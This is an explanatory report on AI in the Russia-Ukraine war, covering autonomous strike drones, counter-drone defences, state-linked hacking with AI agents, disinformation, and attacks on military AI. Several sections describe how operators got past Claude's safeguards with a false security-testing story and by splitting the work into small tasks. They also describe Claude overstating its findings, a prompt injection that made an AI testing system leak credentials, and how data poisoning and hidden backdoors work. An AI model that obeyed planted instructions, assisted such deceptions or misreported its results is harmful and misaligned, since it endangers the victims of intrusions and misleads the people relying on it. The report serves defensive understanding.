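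In 2026 Russia put similar equipment into the Molniya, a cheap winged attack drone. Ukraine says tests over the city of Zaporizhzhia began in May. By 3 July Russia was using the autonomous version there in large numbers, according to *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026). Three days later one of these drones killed three civilians near a petrol station.

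This is the best-documented attack so far. The *New York Times* investigated it, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence. The drone flew in a group of about six, which had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator and transmitted no radio signals. The Jetson module in the drone that killed the three people was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could see its stored terrain images and the code listing the kinds of object it was trained to attack. It was programmed to fly to the petrol station and select its final target there itself, probably the propane tanks.

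The missing antennas show that nobody was steering, but a drone flying to preset coordinates wouldn't need an antenna either. The evidence for target choice comes from the code, which the public knows about only through Ukrainian officials and experts. Reporters did see and photograph the modules from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were.

The drone also missed, failing to get around a building next to the petrol station and exploding there, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). A pilot with a working video link might well have seen the building. Other drones in the attack failed to detonate. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) called the attack the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians, though the OECD entry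 had reported V2U attacks on groups of people, including at markets, a year earlier.

The same module has turned up in larger weapons. UNITED24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech* reported that Ukrainian intelligence had found one in a Shahed-type long-range drone in June 2025. In August 2026, Ukrainian intelligence announced that it had found another in a new cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. The missile's module dated from March 2025, well after Western export restrictions began. The modules cost a few hundred dollars each and are easy to buy from resellers. Finding one in wreckage does not by itself show what its software did, and the one in the Shahed may have mainly processed video.

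### What Ukraine has learned from its own drones

Ukraine's developers also started on machine vision because Russian jamming kept cutting off their pilots. One manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw", according to the Institute for the Study of War. Lock-on usually worked on longer-range winged drones, but on small quadcopters it had trouble with moving targets, and the cheap cameras couldn't recognise a target from 500 m away. Russia had also placed many of its jammers along the front line instead of next to likely targets, so pilots often lost the link soon after launch, before the drone was close enough to its target for last-stage guidance to help. Both armies turned to fibre-optic drones while they waited for the software to improve.

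The AI has since improved. In October 2026 a Ukrainian user told Radio Svoboda that it could spot a target from a kilometre away, even one the pilot couldn't see. This is one satisfied user's account, not a trial result, but the distance is twice that at which the cameras failed in 2025. An analyst with Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment said in August that drones were increasingly completing attacks after Russian jamming had cut the link, according to 24 Канал, a Ukrainian news channel.

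Ukraine was testing drones that choose their own targets before it admitted doing so. Toggweiler reported in *Ukraine* in June 2026 that a Ukrainian unit had used autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers and destroy a truck in a test two years earlier. Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are running further tests in Crimea. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises President Zelensky, said in September that Russia had pulled ahead and that Ukraine was not yet using the technology on a large scale. RT, a Russian state outlet, carried his remarks, so the wording deserves some caution, although it fits with the Ukrainian accounts of tests.

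The biggest gap in this record is the lack of reliable success rates. Armies publish videos of hits but rarely of misses, and manufacturers' figures usually come from selected conditions. A fair comparison would count every launch, with and without lock-on, under the same jamming and against similar targets. These drones can clearly hit targets without a radio link, but how often they do is unknown without such a comparison.

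### Has the AI revolution arrived?

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither army had used AI drones at scale, and that both needed more time, testing and money to do so. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* had similarly found that March that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". CSIS defined autonomy strictly, as a system's ability to reach its goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings.

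The institute's own paper contained some of the contrary evidence. It relayed reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 swarm drones a day that chose their own targets and could strike without an operator's approval. That is roughly 900 to 1,500 a month, which most armies would consider more than a small trial. But these were test flights in groups of two to six, and they made little difference compared with the huge number of piloted drones at the front.

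By late 2026 the finding is out of date for last-stage guidance, which both armies use widely, but only partly out of date for independent target choice. Russia has moved from test groups to sending waves of autonomous Molniyas over one city, but press accounts still call the system experimental, and its best-known attack ended at the wrong building. The institute expected such drones to begin with particular kinds of target, such as armour or aircraft. Propane tanks fit that pattern fairly well because they have a simple shape, don't move and aren't concealed. Picking out a camouflaged gun in a wood is much harder, and there is little public evidence that either side's drones can do it reliably.

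The institute was right that piloted drones would not disappear within months, so jammers remain worth having. Fried (2025) argues in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* that counter-drone measures are improving so quickly that it is unclear how long drones will dominate. But allied planners shouldn't count on enemy drones in the next war having a radio link to jam. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises US forces to assume that their own links will mostly be poor or absent, and an opponent who expects the same will build drones that can work without a link.

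### Stopping the drone itself

A defender who can't cut a drone's radio link can still destroy the drone, block its path or blind its camera. Self-steering drones are not especially hard to shoot down. Ukraine reported its first interceptions of Russian AI drones in July 2026, according to the Ukrainian site Infoline. The difficulty is shooting down hundreds a night at a bearable cost.

The cost gap is clearest with interceptor missiles. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, Kasapoğlu puts the cost of a Shahed at $20,000 to $30,000, a German IRIS-T interceptor at about $450,000 and a top-end Patriot PAC-3 at around $3.7 million. The defender therefore spends at least 15 times as much per shot as the attacker, and more than 120 times as much with a PAC-3. Russia launched over 8,000 drones and decoys of this family in May 2026. Firing one IRIS-T at each would have cost $3.6 billion, while the drones cost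 at most about $240 million. A missile may still be worth firing at a drone heading for a power station, but no ally has 8,000 to spare every month.

| Defence | How it works | Cost per shot | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns out radio or satellite signals | Close to nothing | Little effect once the drone steers itself |
| Missiles | Home in and explode | $450,000 to $3.7 million in Kasapoğlu's examples | Price and small stocks |
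| Guns | Fill the drone's path with bullets or fragments | Low per round, but a kill takes many rounds | Range of a few kilometres at most; stray rounds |
| Interceptor drones | Ram the attacker or explode beside it | One small drone per attempt, far below a missile | Must be faster than the attacker |
| Nets | Catch the drone or set it off early | None after installation, apart from repairs | Cover fixed places only; heavy warheads get through |
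| Microwaves | A strong pulse upsets or burns out electronics | Mostly electricity, after a costly purchase | Short range; can damage friendly equipment |
| Lasers | Heat one spot until it fails, or dazzle the camera | Mostly electricity, after a costly purchase | One drone at a time; fog, rain and smoke |
| Smoke and concealment | Hide the target from the camera | Low | Wind; also blinds the defenders |

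Russia is already using faster attack drones to counter interceptor drones, which look like the natural defence against cheap attackers. Of the 96 strike drones Russia launched on 28 August 2026, 70% were jet-powered, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. A propeller-driven interceptor that easily catches an ordinary Shahed may get only one chance at a jet-powered drone, and only if it starts in front of the target.

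Nets are about the oldest technology on the list, and they can stop a drone whether a pilot or software is steering it. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) includes a photograph of a piloted Russian drone caught in a net above a road in Druzhkivka, in eastern Ukraine. An autonomous drone might do worse against nets than a piloted one if its training data didn't include them.

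Microwaves are the closest replacement for jamming, because a single pulse can affect several drones at once. They act on wiring and chips, so they can affect a drone whether or not it is receiving commands. An opponent can add shielding, but Kunertova notes that this makes a drone heavier and more expensive and reduces its endurance, which are hard drawbacks to accept on a cheap drone. She also warns that directed-energy weapons make the power supply more important. A microwave or laser weapon is useless without its generator, so an opponent will have reason to target the generator.

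Smoke has to be in place before the drone locks on, or at least while the drone is still some distance away, because a drone that loses sight of its target in the last second will probably hit it anyway. Thermal cameras can see through some kinds of smoke, and smoke interferes with the defender's own lasers. Decoys can also mislead the drone's model.

### Why losing one layer matters so much

Defenders use several of these methods in sequence, and whatever passes one layer meets the next. If the layers stop fractions *a*, *b* and *c* of the drones that reach them, the number that get through is

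*N* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *c*)

In an invented example, an opponent sends 100 drones. Jamming stops 60%, guns stop half of the remaining 40, and interceptors stop half of the rest, so 10 get through. If the opponent fits the drones with onboard guidance, jamming stops only 10%. Guns then face 90 drones and stop 45, and interceptors stop about half of the rest, so 22 or 23 get through. That is more than twice as many as before, although the guns and interceptors work just as well.

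To get back to 10, the guns and interceptors would each have to stop two-thirds of what they face instead of half. Alternatively, the defender could add a layer, such as microwaves, that stops about 56% of the 22 or 23.

Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that a layer stops the same share of drones however many arrive. Guns overheat and run out of ammunition, and a crew can launch only so many interceptors in a few minutes. If both were already at their limit in the first attack, when they stopped 20 and 10 drones, they would stop the same 30 out of 90 in the second, and 60 would get through. Jamming matters partly because it reduces the number of drones that reach these limited defences.

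### How far to automate the response

Suppose a radar picks up a wave of 20 drones 3 km away. At 180 km/h, they arrive in a minute. An operator who takes three seconds to check and approve each shot would finish all 20 just in time. If the drones are jet-powered and fly at 540 km/h, the operator has only 20 seconds, enough to approve six shots.

Michael Hiatt, the chief technology officer of Epirus, which makes counter-drone weapons, thinks people should eventually give up approving what the weapons do. In *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026), he describes a progression in which humans begin "in the loop", approving the system's actions, and end up outside it after starting the system. He argues that officers in the field worry less about cost than about running out of interceptors, and would trust a directed-energy weapon that conserves them. He has a product to sell, but his point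 about time doesn't depend on that. Navies have accepted for decades that a person may not have time to approve each shot, and the close-in guns on many warships can fire automatically at incoming missiles.

The main reason for caution is that recognition models can fail over changes that a person would think irrelevant (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*). The paper also describes a system that selects a target from faulty sensor data before its operator can override it. A stop button then gives little protection, because a supervisor can rarely notice the error, understand it and react within 20 seconds.

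Having a person approve every shot doesn't necessarily solve this either. In 2003, US Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three airmen. The system had labelled the Tornado an incoming missile, and the crew fired because they had little other information. Human approval adds safety only if the person has information the machine lacks and time to use it.

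Much of the disagreement is about what else might be in the sky. An automatic gun that shoots down an attacking drone kills nobody, which makes it easier to justify than a drone that chooses human targets. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting decisions altogether. The same incentives apply to defensive systems, which can be just as deadly if they hit an ambulance helicopter or their bullets fall on a town.

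Kunertova recommends that NATO delegate authority in advance for when time is short, partly to avoid paralysis and unintended escalation. In practice, a commander could clear friendly aircraft from an area, then allow automatic fire there for one hour against small objects on an attacking course. The human decision would come earlier, when there is time to think. This seems the most workable arrangement for a base in open country, but it is much harder to apply near a busy airport, or over a front line where both sides fly similar drones and some friendly ones have stopped transmitting to avoid detection.

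## AI used against networks and people

Intruders linked to Russian intelligence have used AI to help steal vision software of the kind a drone needs to finish its attack without a pilot. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes how they took the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out its design, parts and suppliers. Anthropic found that they had used AI at every stage. Much of the operation relied on phishing, which means tricking people into giving up access. The tools used to write a convincing phishing email can also be used to forge an order or imitate a general's voice.

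### The stages of an intrusion

Suppose intruders want the design files of a company that makes radio parts for drones. They first find out who works there, which email service it uses and which of its machines they can reach over the internet. They get in through a software flaw or by deceiving an employee. The first computer they reach rarely holds the files, so they move through the network, collecting passwords and trying them on other machines. Finally, they copy the files or, if they want to do damage, delete or encrypt them.

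An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run a command, read the result and choose the next one. Most of an intrusion is slow work of this kind. Agents save time at every stage, but they reduce the skill required mainly at the point of entry, where an intruder may have to find a new flaw and write code to exploit it.

| Stage | What AI agents speed up | What people mostly still do | Main counters |
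|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Mapping exposed machines, profiling staff | Choose the targets | Take unnecessary systems off the internet |
| Gaining entry | Writing lures, finding flaws, writing attack code | Approve the attack | Fast patching, strong sign-in checks |
| Moving through the network | Sorting and testing stolen passwords | Authorise access to sensitive systems | Separate networks, limited permissions |
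| Taking or damaging data | Searching and sorting files | Decide what to take | Alarms on bulk copying, offline backups |

Device-code phishing, the Russian group's main method of gaining access, uses a genuine sign-in page. Televisions and other devices without a keyboard let users sign in by typing a short code into a web page on their phone. The intruder starts such a sign-in and persuades the victim to enter the code, which gives the intruder access to the victim's account. Checking the web address doesn't expose the attack, because the page is real. Administrators can block this kind of sign-in for staff who don't need it.

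### What state-linked groups did with AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

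People also made the most important decisions: they chose the targets, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. The 80 to 90% figure therefore covers only the share of activity.

The group got into only a handful of its targets. Claude often overstated its findings, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Attackers have since automated some of the checking. By 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal had built a workflow that re-tested each finding before adding it to a report, according to Anthropic.

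The operation that took the drone software targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic's attribution fits public reporting that links the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operator also tampered with at least three hotel Wi-Fi providers so that guests' devices connected to its servers, from which it tried to infect them. People still chose the targets and refined the agents' instructions.

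The group's agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware. If one had, they rewrote the malware until the product no longer recognised it. Evading a new detection rule used to take an attacker days or weeks of work, and this loop could reduce that to very little. Defenders can respond by watching what a program does instead of what its code looks like, because a program that steals a mailbox still has to copy thousands of messages, however often the agents rewrite it.

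A third group, Chinese-speaking and probably based in Changsha, shows how much AI can reduce the skill these operations require. Two of its operators were undergraduates. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations and ran agents around the clock to look for flaws in security products and network equipment. One workflow identified more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Another 13 agents collected public material, some of it from US military websites. The link to the Chinese state is weaker here. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, but found that the operators concentrated their hands-on work on victims inside China, which would be unusual for a foreign intelligence service.

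In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug that used a language model to turn written descriptions into commands. The attackers sent it to government bodies in emails impersonating a ministry representative, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*. On an infected computer, it listed hardware and network connections and then copied office documents, according to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* from SSSCIP, Ukraine's state service for communications security. CERT-UA linked the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a group controlled by Russian special services.

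LameHug's AI probably added little skill, because a competent programmer could write its commands in minutes. Using AI does let the commands vary from one computer to the next, which makes them harder to recognise. But malware that relies on an outside model has to contact it over the internet, and defenders can look for that traffic and block it.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) adds cases from May 2026. Russia-linked attackers disguised malware by padding it with harmless AI-written code; one program checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. A North Korean group sent thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and test attack code. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm.

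Google found what it believes is the first AI-developed exploit for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale to get around two-factor authentication, though they would still have needed a valid password. The flaw was an exception that a developer had written into the code by mistake. Ordinary scanners look for crashes and often miss such errors, but a language model can detect that the exception contradicts the purpose of the code. Google alerted the software's maker, probably before anyone used the exploit.

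The companies' evidence has limits because each company sees best what happens on its own services, chooses which cases to publish, and sells AI for defence. The Ukrainian reports provide a partial check, and *War in Ukraine's cyberspace*, from Estonia's state cyber authority (RIA), notes traces of AI-generated code in Wrecksteel, malware that stole files from Ukrainian government bodies. It is well established that state-linked groups use AI in real intrusions, but it is still unclear how many more targets they breach because of it.

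### The agencies' warning and the race to patch

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expect the most advanced models to transform both attack and defence, and warn that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They urge leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, deal with software that its makers no longer support, tighten access controls, and rehearse for breaches.

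The statement is aimed at business leaders and doesn't mention armed forces. It also gives no cases or figures, so outsiders can't check the forecast. The agencies may be relying on secret intelligence. Their advice doesn't depend much on the forecast, though, and they acknowledge that none of the five actions is new.

Faster patching matters because an update also helps attackers. By comparing the old and new versions of a program, they can work out what the maker fixed and then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. The period of exposure is roughly

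days to install the update − days to build an attack

Suppose a company installs updates after 30 days and attackers need 25 days to build an attack. The company is then exposed for 5 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the exposure rises to 28 days. The company would have to install updates within a week to get back to 5 days of exposure.

An office computer can meet that deadline, but a warship's control system may have to wait for a port visit. Engineers will also want to test the update first, because a faulty one could disable the ship. The agencies single out operational systems with long update cycles as a risk. Until the update is installed, the practical defence is to isolate the system and limit who can connect to it. These measures also help against zero-days, for which no update exists.

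### Why small defence suppliers are exposed

A company with 30 employees may make a part that hundreds of drones need. It probably has no full-time security staff. Its mailboxes contain drawings, prices and correspondence with larger customers, who tend to trust its emails. The Russian group copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. According to Breached.company, a security news site, Google reported in February 2026 that groups from China, Iran, Russia and North Korea were targeting the defence industry, with methods ranging from stealing devices on the battlefield to infiltrating supply chains.

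Small size used to offer some protection, because skilled intruders had better things to do. An attack is worthwhile if

*p* × *V* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* the value of what the attacker would gain and *c* the cost of trying. Suppose a supplier's files are worth $50,000 to an intelligence service and an attack has a 10% chance of success. The expected gain is $5,000. A human team that costs $20,000 would leave the supplier alone, but agents that cost $2,000 would make it worth attacking. Anthropic makes the same argument, that cheaper attacks make previously marginal targets viable.

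A weapons programme with more suppliers is more likely to have one breached. If it has *n* suppliers and each has a chance *p* of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 200 suppliers and a 2% chance each, the overall chance is 98%. Halving each supplier's risk only lowers the overall chance to 87%. The formula assumes breaches are independent, but they often aren't, because many suppliers use the same online services. In 2026, criminals who broke into one software provider extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

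Defence ministries therefore need to limit what a single breach can reveal, as well as make breaches rarer. A supplier of brackets, for example, doesn't need the plans for the whole aircraft. Ministries and large contractors could also provide small firms with secure email and round-the-clock monitoring, because more security requirements won't help much if a firm has nobody to carry them out.

Monitoring has to be fast as well. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attack, probably by criminals, that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. An alert that no one reads until the next working day would come too late. Defenders can use AI to sort alerts and lock suspicious accounts automatically, though this will sometimes lock out a legitimate user.

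### Forged orders and cloned voices

In March 2022 hackers circulated a fake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. The video was crude, the government had warned the public to expect something like it, and Zelensky quickly posted a genuine video in reply. Convincing fakes are now much easier to make. Software can clone a voice from a short recording, and recordings of speeches by most senior officers are available online.

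Security Affairs' *Google* describes "rapport-building" phishing, in which attackers use language models to hold long, realistic conversations and send the malware only once the victim trusts them. A model lets attackers do this with hundreds of people at once, in good Polish or Japanese, whereas a patient human spy could manage only a few.

Stolen material gives a forger a further advantage. The Russian group took over WhatsApp accounts by linking them to devices it controlled, turned off read receipts so that the owners wouldn't notice, and copied their conversations. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. A forger could learn from such messages how a person writes, to whom and about what, though Anthropic doesn't report that the group used them to imitate anyone. In a separate operation in the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator forged defence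 ministry and gendarmerie documents from original design files.

The main defence against forged orders is to confirm important ones through a second channel. For example, an officer who receives an unexpected order to withdraw can call headquarters on a number already on file or ask for a code from a printed table. If a forger has a 5% chance of controlling each channel and the two are independent, the chance of controlling both is 0.25%. If both channels run through the same phone, the second adds almost no protection. Replying to a suspicious WhatsApp message on WhatsApp does not verify it if the forger controls the account.

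Digital signatures do the same job faster. The sender's device uses a secret key to compute a number from the text of the order, and the recipient's device checks that number with a matching public key. If anyone has changed a word or used a different key, the check fails. The signature doesn't depend on how convincing the voice or the writing is, so better AI doesn't weaken it. But it shows only that someone used the right key, and an opponent may have captured the device or coerced its owner.

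Confirmation takes time and requires radio transmissions, and a unit that is jammed or staying silent may be unable to confirm orders. Commanders can decide in advance which orders need confirmation. A unit can answer a request for a fuel report without confirming it, but should confirm an order to surrender, open fire on a new target or abandon a position. Commanders also need a rule for when the second channel fails, such as continuing with the last confirmed order.

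Forgeries can do harm even if nobody believes them, because a battalion that has received three false orders in a week may hesitate over a genuine one. Training exercises should therefore include forged orders and count both how many the staff obey and how many genuine orders they delay or reject. Staff who learn only to be suspicious will obey few forged orders but will delay or reject too many genuine ones.

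### Disinformation and its effects

The PLA has asked industry for tools to deceive on a larger scale. Procurement documents collected by Probasco and colleagues include a request for an "intelligent deepfake system" (deepfakes are realistic fake images, video or sound). The system would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages in a searchable library, swap faces in videos and generate synthetic scenes with sound. The PLA also requested tools to detect deepfakes, including four detection models and three test datasets. Other requests were for portable deepfake systems for Tibet, a language model to gather information on targets for influence, and a platform to simulate how messages spread through social networks.

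These requests do not prove that the PLA has used such systems on foreign troops. China already targets individual soldiers by simpler means than deepfakes. Probasco and colleagues note that it recently published the names and identification numbers of nearly 20 Taiwanese officers.

AI companies have also caught people linked to China and Russia using their models for influence campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company banned accounts connected to Rybar, a Russian network. OpenAI also banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and reported on a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers*. Some accounts that probably originated in China had asked about US federal buildings and face-swapping software. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports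 that one Chinese operator used several AI models, so no single company could see the whole campaign.

The volume of AI-written material is poor evidence of its influence. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on them. Anthropic found little sign of engagement by real people. It rated the campaign category two on the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads beyond where it began. A commercial platform that Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul targeted Malaysian voters with roughly a thousand fake accounts and also reached only category two. Its dashboard showed millions of views, but outsiders could not verify them, and the platform was built to generate artificial views.

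The Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached category four, largely because it had a radio station that broadcast its stories every day. Distribution seems to matter more than the ability to produce text. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group likewise found that AI had given influence campaigns no "breakthrough capabilities", although a pro-Russian campaign had probably cloned the voices of real journalists.

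Even wide reach doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. To measure influence, researchers would have to compare the beliefs or behaviour of similar groups who did and didn't see the material. For troops, the relevant behaviour might be obeying orders, reporting for duty or deserting. The AI companies' case studies contain no such comparison, so they can't show whether these campaigns affect soldiers.

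Reach may also be the wrong measure for military purposes. A public campaign that reaches only 200 people has failed, but a message to one air defence commander that names his daughter's school and tells him to stay at home that night might succeed, even though it would score close to zero on the Breakout Scale. AI makes such tailoring easier, which is a reason to take the PLA's interest in profiling individuals seriously.

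When fakes are rare, most of the videos that detection software flags can be genuine. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 videos are fake, and a detector catches 95% of the fakes but also flags 5% of the genuine videos. It will flag nine or ten fakes and about 500 genuine videos, so only about one in 50 of the flagged videos is fake. An analyst can use such a detector to choose which videos to examine first, but not to establish whether a particular video is fake.

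A camera or editing program can attach a signed provenance record, which states where a file came from and how it was changed. If an army signs all its official videos, soldiers and journalists can check them. But many genuine battlefield videos will have no record, because most phones don't create one and websites often remove it. A valid record also doesn't show that the caption is true. Warning people in advance, as Ukraine did in 2022, is cheaper and needs no equipment, but it only works if people trust whoever gives the warning.

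### Material planted for AI systems to read

Attackers aim some false material at software instead of people. Language models have trouble distinguishing text they should analyse from instructions they should follow. An attacker can exploit this by hiding an instruction in a document or web page, a technique called prompt injection. In 2026 the Russian-speaking criminal mentioned above planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then disclosed the passwords and access keys it held. He then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days with similar techniques. A military AI assistant that reads incoming email could be vulnerable in the same way.

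Engineers can't yet rely on a model to ignore every planted instruction, so they should limit what the model can do. An assistant that summarises foreign news doesn't need to hold passwords or send messages. A person or a separate program should approve any action with serious consequences before the model takes it.

A false story can mislead an intelligence system by appearing in several places, even if it contains no instructions to the system. Staff at Russian state media used Claude to prepare stories that appeared in a chain of outlets, which made a single claim seem independently confirmed. Suppose an analyst's software starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a claim is true, and a report is three times more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Three independent reports raise the odds to 27 to 9, or a 75% probability. If all three come from the same source, they should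 count as one, and the odds are only 3 to 9, or 25%. Software that reads thousands of websites therefore has to trace reports to their source before counting them. This problem differs from the poisoning of a military model's training data because the model itself may be working perfectly.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

AI may favour attackers because they need only one way into a network, while defenders have to protect every machine. It lets attackers search for many possible ways in at once with little effort, and they lose little when an attempt fails. Defenders also have to install fixes without breaking anything, which takes longer than finding the flaw. These problems are worst for organisations with old systems and few staff, such as small suppliers.

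Defenders have advantages of their own. A software company can use AI to search its source code for flaws before release, and a single fix protects every customer who installs it. Google's AI agent Big Sleep has found previously unknown flaws, including one that attackers were about to use, and Google's CodeMender tool repairs flaws automatically. Defenders also know their own network and can monitor every login, whereas an intruder has to explore it without being noticed.

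Ukraine is the best wartime test so far. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that cyberattacks on Ukraine exceeded 3,000 in the first half of 2025, about 20% more than a year earlier, while high-impact incidents fell. UNN's *No critical cyber incidents recorded in Ukraine by the end of 2025* reported that CERT-UA recorded no critical incidents in the second half and that high-level incidents fell by 17%. Attackers distributed somewhat more malware but infected fewer computers.

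These figures suggest that AI has not yet overwhelmed defenders, but they don't show that it favours them. Ukraine has had years of practice and a lot of foreign help, and the statistics omit undetected espionage. The figures also predate much of the AI use that Anthropic described in September 2026. In a Ukrainian report that The Record covered in 2026, officials warned of a growing imbalance between attackers and defenders.

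Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more probably depends on how fast defenders can act on what it finds. A large software company that can repair a flaw within hours is likely to gain more than its attackers do. A shipyard that updates its systems twice a year is likely to lose, because both sides will use AI to find flaws in those systems but only the attackers can act on them quickly. Armed forces have some systems of each kind. In the short run they should expect AI to help their attackers more, particularly against old weapons systems and small suppliers, even if it eventually makes most new software safer.

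### How far AI developers are responsible

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that AI companies have a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about models that others could turn into weapons. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that he was concerned about "cyber weapons" such as Anthropic's Mythos model. That week the White House had issued an executive order setting up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that involves the industry.

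In 2025, Anthropic explained why it continued to release models that people could misuse in this way. It said that the abilities that help attackers are also crucial for defence, and that it builds safeguards into its models. The first point is true, but it doesn't settle who should have access. A company can give a new model to software makers and defence agencies first, so that they can fix flaws before the public gets it.

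Safeguards have stopped some hostile uses and delayed others. Claude refused to help the Russian operator in the Central African Republic name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led security forces to act against them. The operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The Chinese group got past the safeguards in 2025 with a false story about security testing. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger protections, but some may have gone undetected.

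A developer may also be unable to tell who is using its model. Criminals have run attacks with access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers. The LameHug malware used an open-source model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Chinese firms that copy American models can release versions without the original safeguards.

Companies have mixed motives for reporting misuse. WDBO, an American radio station, quoted Anthropic as saying it had a responsibility to disclose misuse. The station also noted that the company planned to sell shares to the public, and that one of its researchers had just announced his resignation over concerns that AI companies, including Anthropic, were not acting responsibly. Disclosure helps defenders whatever the motive, but a company that decides for itself what to publish can leave out its worst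 failures.

Developers cannot prevent all hostile use of their models, but it is reasonable to expect them to check who gets the most capable ones, look for misuse, and warn victims and governments quickly. A developer that lets anyone download a model can do little of this afterwards, so it has to judge the risk before release.

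## Attacks on allied AI systems

Most of the intrusions described so far would have worked as well against a victim without AI. A force that relies on AI also gives an opponent new things to attack: the model, the data it learned from, and the pictures or text it processes. Some of these attacks don't require an intrusion. An older CSET primer on machine-learning security sorts attackers' aims into causing a system to make mistakes, leak information or stop working.

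### Five attacks and the access they need

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Possible effect on a target recogniser | Possible effect on a decision-support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Control of something the sensors observe; knowledge of the model helps | Misses a tank, or reports one that isn't there | Misjudges a situation because of altered inputs |
| Poisoning | A way into the training data or stored documents | Makes more errors, perhaps with one type of vehicle | Bases its advice on false records |
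| Hidden trigger | A way into the training data, or into the model before delivery | Works normally until a chosen mark appears | Works normally until a chosen phrase appears |
| Model theft | The weights, from a server or captured device, or many chances to query the model | Lets the opponent rehearse evasion in private | Shows the opponent what advice commanders are likely to get |
| Prompt injection | Any text the model will read | Little, unless it includes a language model | Leaves out a warning, or misuses a connected tool |

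Data poisoning is easiest when an army doesn't control its training data. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) points out that collecting and labelling data is expensive, so most organisations rely on public or commercial datasets. An attacker who changes enough labels in such a dataset from "tank" to "truck" makes a model trained on it worse at recognising tanks.

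A few hundred corrupted training examples can be enough to compromise even a large model. If 250 pictures in a collection of 100,000 are corrupted (0.25%), an inspector who checks 1,000 at random would see two or three of them on average, and would still have to notice that something is wrong. Many decision-support systems can also be attacked after training, because they look up stored documents before they answer. An intruder who alters those documents can change the advice at once without touching the model.

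A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor, is a form of poisoning that ordinary testing is likely to miss. In a 2017 demonstration that Smith and Ingram describe, a model read normal stop signs correctly but misread a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. A tank recogniser with a similar flaw could score 95% in every trial and still miss any tank with the trigger mark on its turret, because no test picture included the mark. Engineers usually compress a model before they load it onto a drone's small computer, and researchers have shown that compression can itself trigger a backdoor. Testers therefore need to examine the compressed model on the drone's own hardware as well as the original in the data centre.

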